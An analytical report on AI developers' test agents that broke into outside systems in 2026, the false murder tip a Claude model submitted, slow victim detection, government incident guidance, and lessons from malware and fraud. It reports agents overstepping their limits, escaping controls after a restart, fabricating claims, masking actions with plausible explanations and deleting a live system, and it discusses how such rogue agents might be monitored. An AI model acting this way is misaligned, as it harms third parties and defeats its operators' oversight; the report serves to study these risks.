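The agent that the Philadelphia police encountered did not break into anything. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, a Claude model belonging to the AI developer Anthropic filled in a form on a website that collects information about unsolved murders. It claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out forms,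 according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, which relies on the company's own account. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank, according to Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relies on the same account.

Anthropic discovered what had happened on 28 September, 72 days later. That figure measures the operator's delay, although it has circulated as the time the tip went undetected. The police did not learn of the tip until 7 October, 81 days after it was sent. They met Anthropic the following day and only then found the message, still in a spam folder, according to Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia*.

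The spam filter had kept the tip from reaching investigators. The police did not explain why the filter blocked it, and a filter that stops vague messages without a return address could also stop a frightened witness's tip. Still, a defence built for junk mail worked against a novel sender that nobody had recognised. The police said investigators assess every tip before relying on it, so there was a second safeguard. They would probably have missed a human prankster's message in the spam folder for just as long.

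### How many organisations heard from an operator

By the time of Kwon's testimony on 6 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents had done things nobody intended. Information Age reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review and using AI models to help search about 50 petabytes of data. The review covers agent tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), so the total may well have grown since.

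That total does not show how many of the organisations already knew. It also counts organisations, whereas other tallies count incidents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by the co-founder of the security company Mitiga, lists roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. He thinks the true number is over 80 and says that about half of the incidents reached an outside party. One incident can affect many organisations and one organisation can suffer several incidents, so these figures should not be added together, and their difference does not measure concealment.

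Victims who are notified late may no longer have the logs they need to investigate. The same writer warns that companies typically keep the relevant logs for 90 days. Services Australia was notified about a week before logs kept for that long would have been deleted. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. By then, a victim with ordinary settings would have deleted its logs and would have to rely on Google's account of what had happened. CERT-In now advises organisations to keep logs for at least 180 days.

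### The case that nothing new was missed

Sandeep Shukla, who directs the Indian Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, told The Indian Express that the lesson of the Indian cases is about organisations "failing to do their job" rather than AI tools that stray outside their tests. He pointed out that none of the agents had needed a sophisticated or unprecedented method. If he is right, the victims left their systems unsecured and unmonitored, and anyone might have got in. The novelty of AI agents would then not explain why the victims missed the intrusions.

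The details mostly support his view. CERT-In traced all the incidents to conventional lapses such as exposed keys, forgotten test systems and weak passwords. The Australian portal was a dated system that the government now wants to replace with a newer site, and Kwon called the intrusion there "not super-sophisticated". Human attackers use the same routes. The security firm Kaspersky told The Indian Express that more than four in five of the attacks it investigated in 2025 began with a working account, a program exposed to the internet or a trusted partner's access.

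Critics of this view reply that an ordinary weakness becomes more dangerous when agents look for it. CERT-In said that AI found and exploited these weaknesses faster, more exhaustively and at greater scale than human attackers. It had also investigated criminals using AI agents against Indian companies, and found that the time from first access to damage had fallen from days to a few hours. Companies that only partly fixed their weaknesses were attacked again within days, on a larger scale. This is good evidence that old defences will be too slow, which is level 3 naivety. It does less to explain why the victims of the stray research agents noticed nothing, since a slower agent with a valid key would have been just as hard to detect.

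A stronger objection concerns motive. Organisations decide how well to guard a system partly by asking who would want to attack it. An old website full of aggregated health statistics offers a thief almost nothing, so weak defences may have seemed a tolerable risk. The agent broke in because it had a question about medical spending and the site might hold the answer. In Philadelphia, the model picked a murder-tip form at random. Neither target makes much sense for a criminal. The vulnerabilities were ordinary, but a risk estimate based on what criminals want would have been wrong about who might exploit them.

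### Would they have caught a human sooner?

For the break-ins themselves, the answer is probably no. A human can take a lot of data without being noticed, as happened at Medibank, a private Australian health insurer. In 2022 an intruder stole data from its network in a breach that affected about 9.7 million current and former customers. The privacy regulator's case against the company begins with a contractor who had administrator access to almost the entire network (Hollingworth, 2024, *Court filing reveals how Medibank data breach unfolded*). The regulator alleges that Medibank missed alerts from its own security software and did not know at the time that anyone had taken customer data (iTnews, *Medibank allegedly missed EDR alerts before data breach*). Someone who copied a few files from a statistics portal and left would have been much harder to catch.

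Services Australia has also been slow to deal with breaches it knew about. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* summarises a national audit, which found that the agency processed only 27 per cent of confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025. This is little evidence of how well the agency detects intruders, but it suggests that the delays of September 2026 were not peculiar to AI. Confirming OpenAI's report within five days seems quick by comparison.

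Services Australia and the Indian organisations were poorly defended when the agents got in, but there is no good evidence that the agents' novelty made them harder to notice. If novelty caused any delay, it was most plausibly in the handling of OpenAI's email.

A human thief might still have been discovered later. Someone who breaks in for money usually has to demand a ransom, sell the data or use it, and any of these can alert the victim. The research agents got what they were looking for and did nothing further with it. CERT-In's advisory covers both kinds of intruder, which allows a rough comparison. The agency found the criminals' campaign through its own investigations but heard of the stray research agents only from their operators. The technology alone cannot explain this difference, since the criminals also used AI agents, but damage and demands for money give victims something to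 investigate.

Speed and disruption can have the same effect. On 27 November an attack affected services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and the government acknowledged it that day. Yeni Şafak's *Cyberattack on UK pensions system ‘enabled using AI,’ says Burnham* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham later said the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools. The attacker's identity remains unclear, so the case may have involved human criminals throughout. But like the noisy attack on Hugging Face, it suggests that institutions can notice agents that cause enough disruption.

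### A sample chosen by the operators

Nearly all the unnoticed cases are public because an AI developer searched its own records and reported what it found. Developers with large security teams and pressure from worried governments are the most likely to do both. A criminal gang will not tell its victims, and a small company may never check whether its agent has entered a stranger's database. The known cases therefore include many test agents from a few rich laboratories and hardly any agents from anyone else, so nobody can use them to estimate how often agents break in.

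They are more useful for estimating how often victims notice, provided that the developer's search does not depend on whether the victim complained. Anthropic's review comes closest to this. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* reports that the review covered more than 141,000 test runs and found that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations. Two of the three had not detected the activity before Anthropic disclosed it, which implies that the third had. Three cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but they are enough to show that victims sometimes notice. OpenAI could provide a much better estimate by publishing how many of the more than 100 organisations it contacted already knew.

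## Government rules and guidance after the first intrusions

Governments began responding to the 2026 intrusions within days. By mid-November, American agencies had defined a new kind of incident and Australia had promised a law. But most government measures were still voluntary or only planned by early December. The only binding measure in the table below was an order from Australia's Department of Home Affairs to other parts of the Australian government.

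The table counts days from 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. Most rows show only how long it took to write or announce something, and neither step by itself ends an adaptation lag.

| Measure | Date (2026) | Days since 16 July | Legal force | Whom it covers | Naivety it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian advice on using agents safely | 24 July | 8 | Advice | Organisations that deploy agents | Level 1, among operators |
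| Australian taskforce and rapid review | 24 September | 70 | Inquiry | Federal agencies | Levels 1 and 2 |
| White House accord | 29 September | 75 | Voluntary | Six American companies | Levels 1 and 3, among developers |
| Australian order to check old systems | About 29 September | 75 | Binding | Federal departments and agencies | Level 3 |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | 16 October | 92 | Voluntary | Mainly developers and testers of agents | Levels 1 to 3, among developers |
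| UK plan for incident reporting | By early November | At most 110 | Minister's statement | Undecided | Level 1 |
| Australian AI safety law | 10 November | 117 | Proposal, with a bill due in 2027 | Developers of the most advanced models | Level 1, through notification |
| US talks on reporting attacks | 12 November | 119 | Discussion | Undecided | Level 1 |

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence agency, issued advice about AI agents on 24 July, three days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. It told organisations that use agents to limit their permissions, monitor what they do and keep a way of stopping them. For organisations that might encounter somebody else's agent, it offered little more than a reminder about basic security. Nobody in the Australian government yet knew that an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare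 portal five weeks earlier.

### A new kind of incident

On 16 October, three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in developers' current training and testing of AI agents. One was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. The others were the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). All three write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI" because an executive order of 29 September required the government to change its vocabulary.

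The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an event in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for limiting the agent's task or keeping humans in charge of it. These measures may be implicit. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any "adversarial source" directed it. The agencies therefore treat an agent's actions as instructed if it obeys commands that a criminal has hidden in a web page, a trick known as prompt injection. They also define a near-miss as an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

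The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident. A cybersecurity incident is usually defined as one in which a computer system or its data is the target. The same event can be both, as the July attack would count as a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. The agencies' examples of control incidents include, besides hacking, unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery.

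A category like this could have helped OpenAI in June, when its staff traced suspicious activity to their own agents and let the test continue. The practices call for operators to shut down the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents and check whether those were involved. Before restarting, operators should show that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agents did. A replay would not have been enough in July, because OpenAI's agents found a new way out within about a day of the restart. The agencies also advise operators to attack their own controls before relying on them, and to expect agents to often find and exploit configuration mistakes.

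Victims will find the definition hard to apply during an attack because they cannot see what the agent's operator told it to do. This is why Hugging Face had to guess in July whether the agent was acting on instructions.

The National Law Review overlooks Australia's July advice when it calls the practices the first government effort to advise on the risks of agents. It is more convincing when it predicts that the practices, though voluntary, will become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. The new definitions could then appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits before any legislature adopts them.

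### Guidance for developers and guidance for victims

The co-founder of the security company Mitiga complained in TechRadar that the practices neglect victims. None of the organisations he listed was training or testing an agent when an incident affected it, so none belonged to the document's main audience. The agencies tell developers to monitor the model, the software around it, the machine it runs on and the network, but leave out accounts and access tokens, where a victim would see an agent's activity. They also advise a developer to cancel only the credentials it controls, so the victim has to find and cancel the rest. Mitiga sells security services to potential victims, but these omissions are real.

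The agencies chose that audience deliberately. CISA said it had in mind "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal fit that description. Only a few companies build such agents, and if those companies contain their agents better, every potential victim is safer, including small clinics that will never read the practices. The practices offer much less protection against criminals, who will not follow them and whose attacks are not control incidents.

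One of the practices would directly benefit victims. The agencies ask developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if only as a stepping stone, and to share timelines and transcripts with the people responding. Services Australia got only a short, late email and an offer of evidence.

Other guidance does address potential victims. Around the end of August, the NSA told organisations to list what is on their networks, install security updates and require more than a password at login, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* advises large organisations to analyse the logs of internet-facing services promptly and to approve some automatic responses in advance. The NSA wrote its guidance to counter hostile humans who use AI to speed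 up their work. The same precautions help against stray test agents, which exploit the same weaknesses. But staff who assume an intruder is a criminal may not think to call an AI developer.

NIST also plans to revise its general guide to incident response, a change that would affect many organisations besides AI developers. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST based the plan on a workshop with more than 400 participants. They warned that ordinary monitoring may miss unauthorised agent actions, and that disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent with access to many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. These warnings concern level 1 and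 level 3 naivety among ordinary organisations, but NIST has yet to write the guidance to address them.

### Self-policing in Washington

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to set up internal controls and a team to check them, use an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the work. The text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* includes a commitment to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

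The accord is not a law. It does not name a common auditor or a method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose who inspects it and how. If the companies keep their promises, the accord could prevent failures like those at OpenAI in June and July. But none of its four layers of control requires a company to tell a victim what happened, so an organisation in the position of Services Australia would be no better informed.

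Trump defended this approach to reporters. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he said, adding that the companies understood they had to do it, according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*. The signatories said that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", but accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The Trump administration also objects that slower development would give China the lead in AI and could compromise American national security, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*. In Australia, the opposition's cybersecurity spokesman, Aaron Violi, said it welcomed the government's plans for safeguards but wanted them to "promote rather than stifle innovation", according to a news report reposted by HeadTopics as *Australia to impose criminal penalties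 on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

These warnings concern what would be called level 4 naivety in prey, where the defence itself does harm. They apply most strongly to rules that would hold back a model's release. A duty to report an intrusion exposes a developer to embarrassment and legal risk, but it hardly slows research. Finding the intrusions is more expensive, but OpenAI was already paying for a large review without a law requiring it.

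Trump's AI task force, a group of advisers, also discussed on 12 November how to encourage banks, energy companies, emergency services and other critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks. Emil Michael, its vice chair and the Defense Department's technology lead, described progress on national standards under which developers would report safety incidents. Members also discussed ways for infrastructure companies to disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) notes that the official statement did not specify whether reporting would be compulsory or which sectors it would cover.

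Meanwhile, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that monitor for threats and exchange warnings about them, was due to expire in December. The harm from losing that protection could outweigh the good the November talks had done so far.

### The laws that Australia and Britain plan

The Australian government moved faster than the table suggests, because it did not learn of the Australian intrusion until September. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed it on 24 September, the government was setting up a taskforce to investigate it, review AI-related cyber incidents and consider whether anyone had committed an offence, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 10 November, 61 days after OpenAI's email, ministers released the 18 recommendations of a rapid review by government agencies, accepted all of them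 and promised legislation.

The proposed law would apply to companies that have the most advanced AI models and want to operate in Australia. They would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, let outsiders evaluate their models and notify the government "rapidly" of incidents. They would also have to publish their safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that ministers have yet to define which companies count, what an incident is or how fast "rapidly" is. They have not set a starting date either. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives 2027 as the expected date for the standards to reach parliament.

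A notification deadline running from the day OpenAI found the incident in its own records could have shortened the delay in the Medicare case by roughly a month. The rest of the delay came from OpenAI's failure to notice what its agent was doing, so the planned duty to maintain security controls may matter more than the duty to report.

Reporting rules can also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a company that finds none has none to report. The Australian review recommended exploring limits on how the authorities may use what a company discloses. A parliamentary committee had already asked for such protections in October, but the ministers' announcement of the planned duties did not mention them. The American task force was considering similar protections for infrastructure companies.

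Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the review made clear that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". Outsiders cannot check his description against the review, because the government has published only its recommendations. Albanese suggested that the government withheld the rest for national security reasons.

Britain's plan is less developed. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was likely to include protections against AI threats, focused on reporting and disclosing incidents. He also called it "likely, if not inevitable" that AI agents would breach the country's cyber defences.

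### How quickly governments adapted

On a favourable reading, governments recognised and named a new kind of threat within about three months. They also saw that the intruder might be an ordinary company's test agent rather than a criminal's tool. National cybersecurity agencies therefore no longer look naive at level 1, even if the people watching a particular server still are.

Some of this speed came from work that governments had begun before the intrusions. NIST held its workshop on 14 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and the White House had asked for such guidance in its July 2025 action plan. The Australian government committed to national AI standards in July 2026, before it knew about the Medicare portal. The intrusions gave both governments reasons to hurry and examples to work from. For these reasons, 92 or 117 days is too optimistic an estimate of how long a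 government would need to respond to a complete surprise.

The main weakness of the new texts is that they are mostly voluntary. CNA reports that AI companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. A voluntary standard depends on the same companies to do better. The most detailed text addresses developers, which is less of a concern because they are in the best position to stop their own agents. Governments have mostly chosen the right kind of defence, monitoring and notification, but so far in a form that is probably too weak, which is level 3.

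### Repairs at the institutions that were hit

The clearest change in defences is at Services Australia, where an agent can no longer use the route taken in the break-in. Staff were strengthening the portal on 14 September, the first working day after they read OpenAI's email. The agency has since shut down the old system and moved its data to an address it considers safer, according to Playtech's *După incidentul OpenAI, sistemele informatice intră sub lupă*, a Romanian report based on ABC News Australia. It had done so by about the end of September, a little over three months after the break-in but within about three weeks of the email.

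Other government systems may have similar weaknesses, and the Home Affairs order is meant to find them. Departments must check the most important systems by the end of 2026 and the rest by the end of March 2027, with particular attention to outdated technology. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* describes the aim as finding configuration weaknesses that AI agents could exploit. The order is binding, but a department can finish its check on time without having repaired anything. Even if it repaired everything, that would not help staff notice an agent that logs in with a valid key.

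Services Australia had also handled OpenAI's email as an ordinary tip about a flaw. In response, the government intends to clarify how agencies should report and escalate such warnings, according to HeadTopics. This remedy for level 2 naivety is easy to carry out, and it would also work for warnings about human intruders.

In October, officials took several Australian government websites offline and urgently patched them after security researchers abroad used AI to find weaknesses in a popular programming language. The warning again came from outside, but this time it was about a weakness rather than a break-in. Two of Britain's own pilot programmes have helped to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, and the government plans to build on them with advanced AI. The programmes may have begun before the intrusions, in which case they were preparation rather than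 a response.

A later intrusion that the victim's own staff caught sooner would be better evidence of learning. The November attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is a possible example, but it affected services people were using, so staff would probably have noticed it just as quickly in June.

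## Malware, botnets and online fraud as earlier experience

Most of the defences that institutions can use against AI agents predate them. Security teams developed these defences over nearly forty years of dealing with hostile software, which also acts without a person at the keyboard. This experience could help institutions deal with agents, just as bandicoots' history with dingoes may help them deal with dogs. It could also mislead institutions if agents only partly resemble the earlier software.

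### The Morris worm, 1988

On 2 November 1988, a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, began spreading across the internet, which then connected just over 60,000 machines and served mainly researchers. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, had written it. Earlier viruses had mostly infected personal computers. The audit office of the US Congress described Morris's program as the first to spread over a network without a user's help (GAO, 1989). The people who ran the network were therefore dealing with this kind of program for the first time.

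The 1988 Morris worm entered computers through flaws in two widely used programs, by guessing passwords, and through a setting that let users move between trusted machines without a password. In transit it looked like legitimate traffic. People noticed it because it kept copying itself until the infected machines slowed down and ran short of storage. According to GAO, the first reports came at 9 p.m. Eastern time, and many sites had reported it within an hour. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, researchers at Cornell spotted it at 5 p.m. By either account, it was detected within hours.

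Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected. The usual figure of 6,000 reportedly came from someone taking an estimate that 10% of the machines at MIT were infected and applying that rate to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet put the total at 1,000 to 3,000.

University programmers disassembled the worm, and by late Thursday night a group at Berkeley had posted repairs for both flaws. Most sites were clean by Friday evening. But users had not known whom to tell, and there was no plan for such an emergency. Many sites disconnected themselves from the network, which kept the worm out but also cut them off from news of the repairs. This is an example of level 4 naivety, in which the defence itself does harm. One warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away.

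Two scientists at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent 72 hours coordinating the response to the worm and recommended a permanent team. On 14 November, 12 days after the worm appeared, a DARPA deputy director and the head of a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University agreed to start one, according to Claims Journal (2015). DARPA (1988) announced the first computer emergency response team on 13 December. The adaptation lag was therefore between 12 and 41 days, depending on when the team could first take calls, which is fast for a new institution.

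The fixes spread more slowly. More than a month after the worm, several vendors had reportedly not supplied fixes for the two flaws. Intruders also broke into several internet sites that November and December through another known flaw. One site's vendor had not supplied the fix, and another site had received it but not installed it.

The worm was also easy to notice. Experts told GAO that a slightly improved version could have erased files, or gone undetected for weeks while it changed information. Victims recognized the intrusion quickly largely because the worm made no effort to avoid notice, as was also the case with the agents at Hugging Face.

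### Conficker and the machines nobody cleaned

When the Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, institutions had twenty years of experience with computer worms. About a month earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that Conficker exploited. The worm still infected millions of Windows computers because many owners had not installed the patch.

Conficker turned these computers into a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that someone controls remotely. Defenders usually disable a botnet by finding the controller's server and shutting it down. Conficker's creators made this difficult by not using a fixed server. Each infected machine used the date to calculate a new list of 250 internet addresses every day and checked them for instructions. Defenders had to block every address on the list, because the creators needed to register only one to reach the machines.

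Security researchers worked out the formula and could calculate each day's addresses in advance. In February 2009 Microsoft, security companies, academics and organisations that manage internet addresses announced an alliance that became known as the Conficker Working Group. Its members registered or blocked the addresses before the worm's creators could use them. They pointed many of the addresses at their own servers, called sinkholes, so that infected machines connected to those instead.

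The malware's authors responded within weeks. From 1 April a new version generated 50,000 addresses a day, spread over more than 100 national and other domains, and each infected machine tried 500 of them. The defenders needed address registries around the world to cooperate, and they largely did. But the new version also let infected machines pass updates directly to each other. That month the malware's authors used this to install a spam program and fake antivirus software on some of the machines.

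The sinkholes cut off most of the botnet but did not remove the worm from any machine. Infected machines accepted only instructions signed with the cryptographic key of the worm's creators, so the defenders could not order them to delete it. Owners had little reason to act, since their computers mostly still worked, and the worm blocked access to security updates. Six years later the creators had abandoned the botnet, but researchers at Delft University of Technology found nearly a million machines still infected. They found no visible effect from the national centres that several countries had set up to help with the clean-up.

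The Working Group chose the right kind of defence and adapted it quickly. The clean-up showed level 3 naivety, in which the right measure is applied too weakly, and it failed among millions of owners rather than the experts. Similarly, a security agency can learn about AI agents in a month while a small company leaves the same password exposed for years.

### Online fraud

Card fraud is a closer precedent than viruses for an AI agent that logs in with a valid key. A scanner can look for a virus's hostile code, but a payment with a stolen card is an ordinary payment made by the wrong person. Banks' systems therefore judge behaviour by comparing each payment with the customer's usual amounts, places, devices and times. They calculate a fraud risk score and block or question payments that score too high.

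Because fraud is rare, a scoring system can flag more honest payments than fraudulent ones. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and the system flags 90% of fraudulent payments and 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 payments, it flags 90 of the 100 frauds and 999 of the 99,900 honest payments, or about eleven false alarms for each fraud it catches. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more fraud. Unauthorised agent actions are presumably a far smaller share of the events in a company's logs, so a system that looked for them would raise more false alarms for each one it caught.

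Offenders also learn from banks' fraud scoring. They test a stolen card with a small purchase and know within seconds whether the bank has declined it. When banks put chips in cards, counterfeit cards became much harder to use in shops, and fraud moved to online purchases, where the chip isn't read. Other offenders persuade customers to make the payment themselves. The device, password and person are then all genuine, so the bank has little to score except the destination and the amount.

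Fraud teams continually retrain their systems and have kept losses at a level that banks can bear, but they have not stopped fraud. Since October 2024, Britain's payments regulator has required banks to reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending money, which gives banks a stronger reason to detect fraud. With AI agents, the operator is often the company best placed to detect a break-in, but the victim usually bears the initial costs.

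### What carries over to AI agents

Behaviour-based detection should carry over best to AI agents. An intruder has to read stored passwords to steal them, and a security tool can raise an alert when a program reads passwords it has never needed before, whether the intruder is a criminal, a worm or a language model.

Least privilege, the practice of giving each account only the access its job requires, also works on agents. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) cites an Amazon coding agent that was given a routine bug fix in December 2025. It deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. An agent without permission to delete the system could not have done so, whatever it concluded was the most efficient solution.

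The Conficker Working Group depended on shared indicators, technical details that help others spot the same threat. Victims of AI agents can share indicators too, although details such as an internet address may be useless by the next day. The Morris worm showed that people in an emergency need to know whom to call, which is why rehearsing a response is valuable. A rehearsal for incidents involving agents would have to include calling AI developers, a step that few existing plans are likely to contain.

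Security experts broadly want these measures extended to agents. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere to rank possible projects. Incident sharing ranked second for importance and permission frameworks for agents third, while incident response playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell agent oversight or security testing. The ranking reflects what experts think institutions lack, so it is weak evidence that the old methods already protect anyone from agents.

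### What may not carry over

A fixed signature, such as the exact code of a known virus, identifies only software that stays the same. Agents can write new code for each target. One expert interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues warned that each deployment may be unique, with nothing in common for a scanner to match.

Defenders against the Conficker worm succeeded by taking over the internet addresses its controller might have used to send commands. An AI agent can choose its next step without a controller, so cutting off commands would not necessarily stop it. But the agent needs a model to reason, and if a company hosts that model, the company can switch it off. This would work better than taking over addresses, provided that defenders can identify the company and it responds promptly. If the agent runs an open-weight model on its operator's own machines, no hosting company can switch it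 off.

Defences that assume attackers act at human speed are also vulnerable, as Hugging Face found over a weekend in July. But the Morris worm spread to thousands of machines overnight, and banks already score payments for fraud risk in a fraction of a second. Speed is a new problem mainly where a response waits for a person to read an alert or a manager to approve a shutdown.

Finally, there may be nobody to arrest. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the conviction of Conficker's creators, which made sense because somebody had written the worm on purpose. No one had ordered the agents to attack Hugging Face. Technical defences can stop an intrusion whether or not there is a culprit, so having nobody to arrest mainly makes it harder to deter later ones.

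### Frameworks built around human adversaries

Bollinger and colleagues argue that the problem extends beyond particular tools to the frameworks of threat intelligence, the work of collecting evidence about attackers and predicting what they will do. These frameworks, they say, are based on the assumption that attackers have human motives, work on human timescales, and face the limits of human minds and organisations. Analysts who meet an unfamiliar group backed by Russia can draw on decades of writing about Russian policy to guess what it wants. They have no such background for an agent that has escaped its operator's control, a situation one expert compared to an alien invasion.

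The researchers, working through the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, spent twelve weeks on the study and interviewed 14 unnamed specialists in security, open-source investigation and AI safety. To describe a rogue agent, they adapted the Diamond Model, a standard way for analysts to describe an intrusion in terms of the adversary, its capabilities, its infrastructure and its victim. They chose it because it relies on what analysts can observe, can be used with incomplete information and is already familiar to security teams.

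They filled in the diamond model for two imagined cases. In the first, an agent escapes its developer and gathers computing power and money. Three corners can still be filled in, but the adversary corner is nearly empty because the agent has no associates to trace and its aims are unclear. In the second, an institution gives an agent legitimate access, and the agent gradually goes beyond what anyone intended. The model fits this case badly because there is no intrusion to analyse, there may be no single incident, and the institution that runs the agent is also its victim.

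The paper then rates 12 observable traces for how easily an outside investigator could monitor them and how much they would reveal. The table gives six of them, with a comparison to the two best-documented intrusions of 2026.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Visible in the 2026 intrusions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users publish, showing an AI system misbehaving | High | High | No, because these were internal agents without public users |
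| Far more work than the task needs, or great skill spent on a trivial goal | High | High | Plainly at Hugging Face, barely at the Medicare portal |
| Network traffic to companies that host advanced models | Medium | High | Probably not, since OpenAI was running its own models |
| Plausible explanations that hide what the agent is doing | Medium | High | Only in OpenAI's own records |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other machines | Low without regulators' help | High | Partly, at Hugging Face |
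| Continuous activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low | Yes, at Hugging Face |

Only the top two traces received high ratings on both counts. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 published conversations and found 698 credible incidents of scheming or similar behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. However, these were mostly signs of bad behaviour in conversation, and such a search cannot detect an agent inside a private test.

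Three experts gave the rating for excessive effort, and they agreed that what a system produces is the most reliable sign. A human attacker does the minimum to save effort, whereas an agent may disguise an entire program when hiding one function would be enough. This predicted the Hugging Face attack well, where agents with administrator-level control searched for clues about a test. It would not have helped Services Australia, because the intruder there took a few files and left.

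The experts distrusted pace as a sign of an agent because an agent can be told to work only during office hours. Their caution is reasonable for future agents that try to hide. The agents at Hugging Face did not try to hide, so their pace helped reveal them.

An OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal on 19 June. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in their study, published on 23 June, that nobody had confirmed a real case.

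### Do existing rules already cover it?

Some interviewees thought it was a mistake to look for signs peculiar to AI. A software engineer called this "futile", because agents increasingly use the same devices and channels as people, and advised defenders to treat agents as human intruders. The security software company Elastic reached a similar conclusion after the July attack. It called the route described in the published account "familiar" and matched it stage by stage with detection rules that its customers could already switch on.

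The agents had got in with a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face machine reveal its files and then run the agents' code. Elastic has rules that raise an alert when a data-processing program unexpectedly opens a command line or downloads a file. Other rules respond to password theft, a burst of requests for stored secrets, or contact with an unusual outside address. Some detect the use of a working key from a new place. A rule of that kind could have alerted the Indian organisations whose exposed keys the research agents used, if those organisations had kept the right logs and had somebody to read the alerts.

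Elastic sells these rules and matched them to the attack after its route was public. It replayed the intrusion with mock data and does not claim complete coverage. The exercise is decent evidence that the agents' actions fell into known categories, but it does not show that a security team would have stopped them. Hugging Face's own tools also raised alerts, and the agents still gained control. Elastic warns that attacks by agents cause a surge of alerts and recommends using a language model to group them.

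Even before July, experts disagreed about relying on unusual behaviour to detect threats. A security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that years of attempts to flag it automatically had "never really succeeded", and that rules written by people for known threats had done better. Another expert thought that looking for unusual behaviour was the best available way to find a threat nobody had seen before. Both views are compatible with Hugging Face's correct but late detection.

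Elastic makes the stronger case about detecting and stopping a break-in. The July attack gives little reason to think that agents require entirely new detection methods. Bollinger and colleagues are more persuasive about what happens once staff ask who is responsible and what the intruder wants. When Elastic drew a Diamond Model of the attack, it could name OpenAI's models as the adversary only because OpenAI had come forward. It also had to list OpenAI as a victim, because the agents had broken through the company's defences on their way out. OpenAI's staff could not have used any rule about intruders to determine in late June whether their own agents' misbehaviour was an attack.

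Security teams may also be slow to collect the evidence that would settle the question. One practitioner said that they do not record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing this does not help them stop it. This is efficient during an emergency, but hundreds of encounters could pass without anyone learning how agents differ from people.

### A campaign with people in charge

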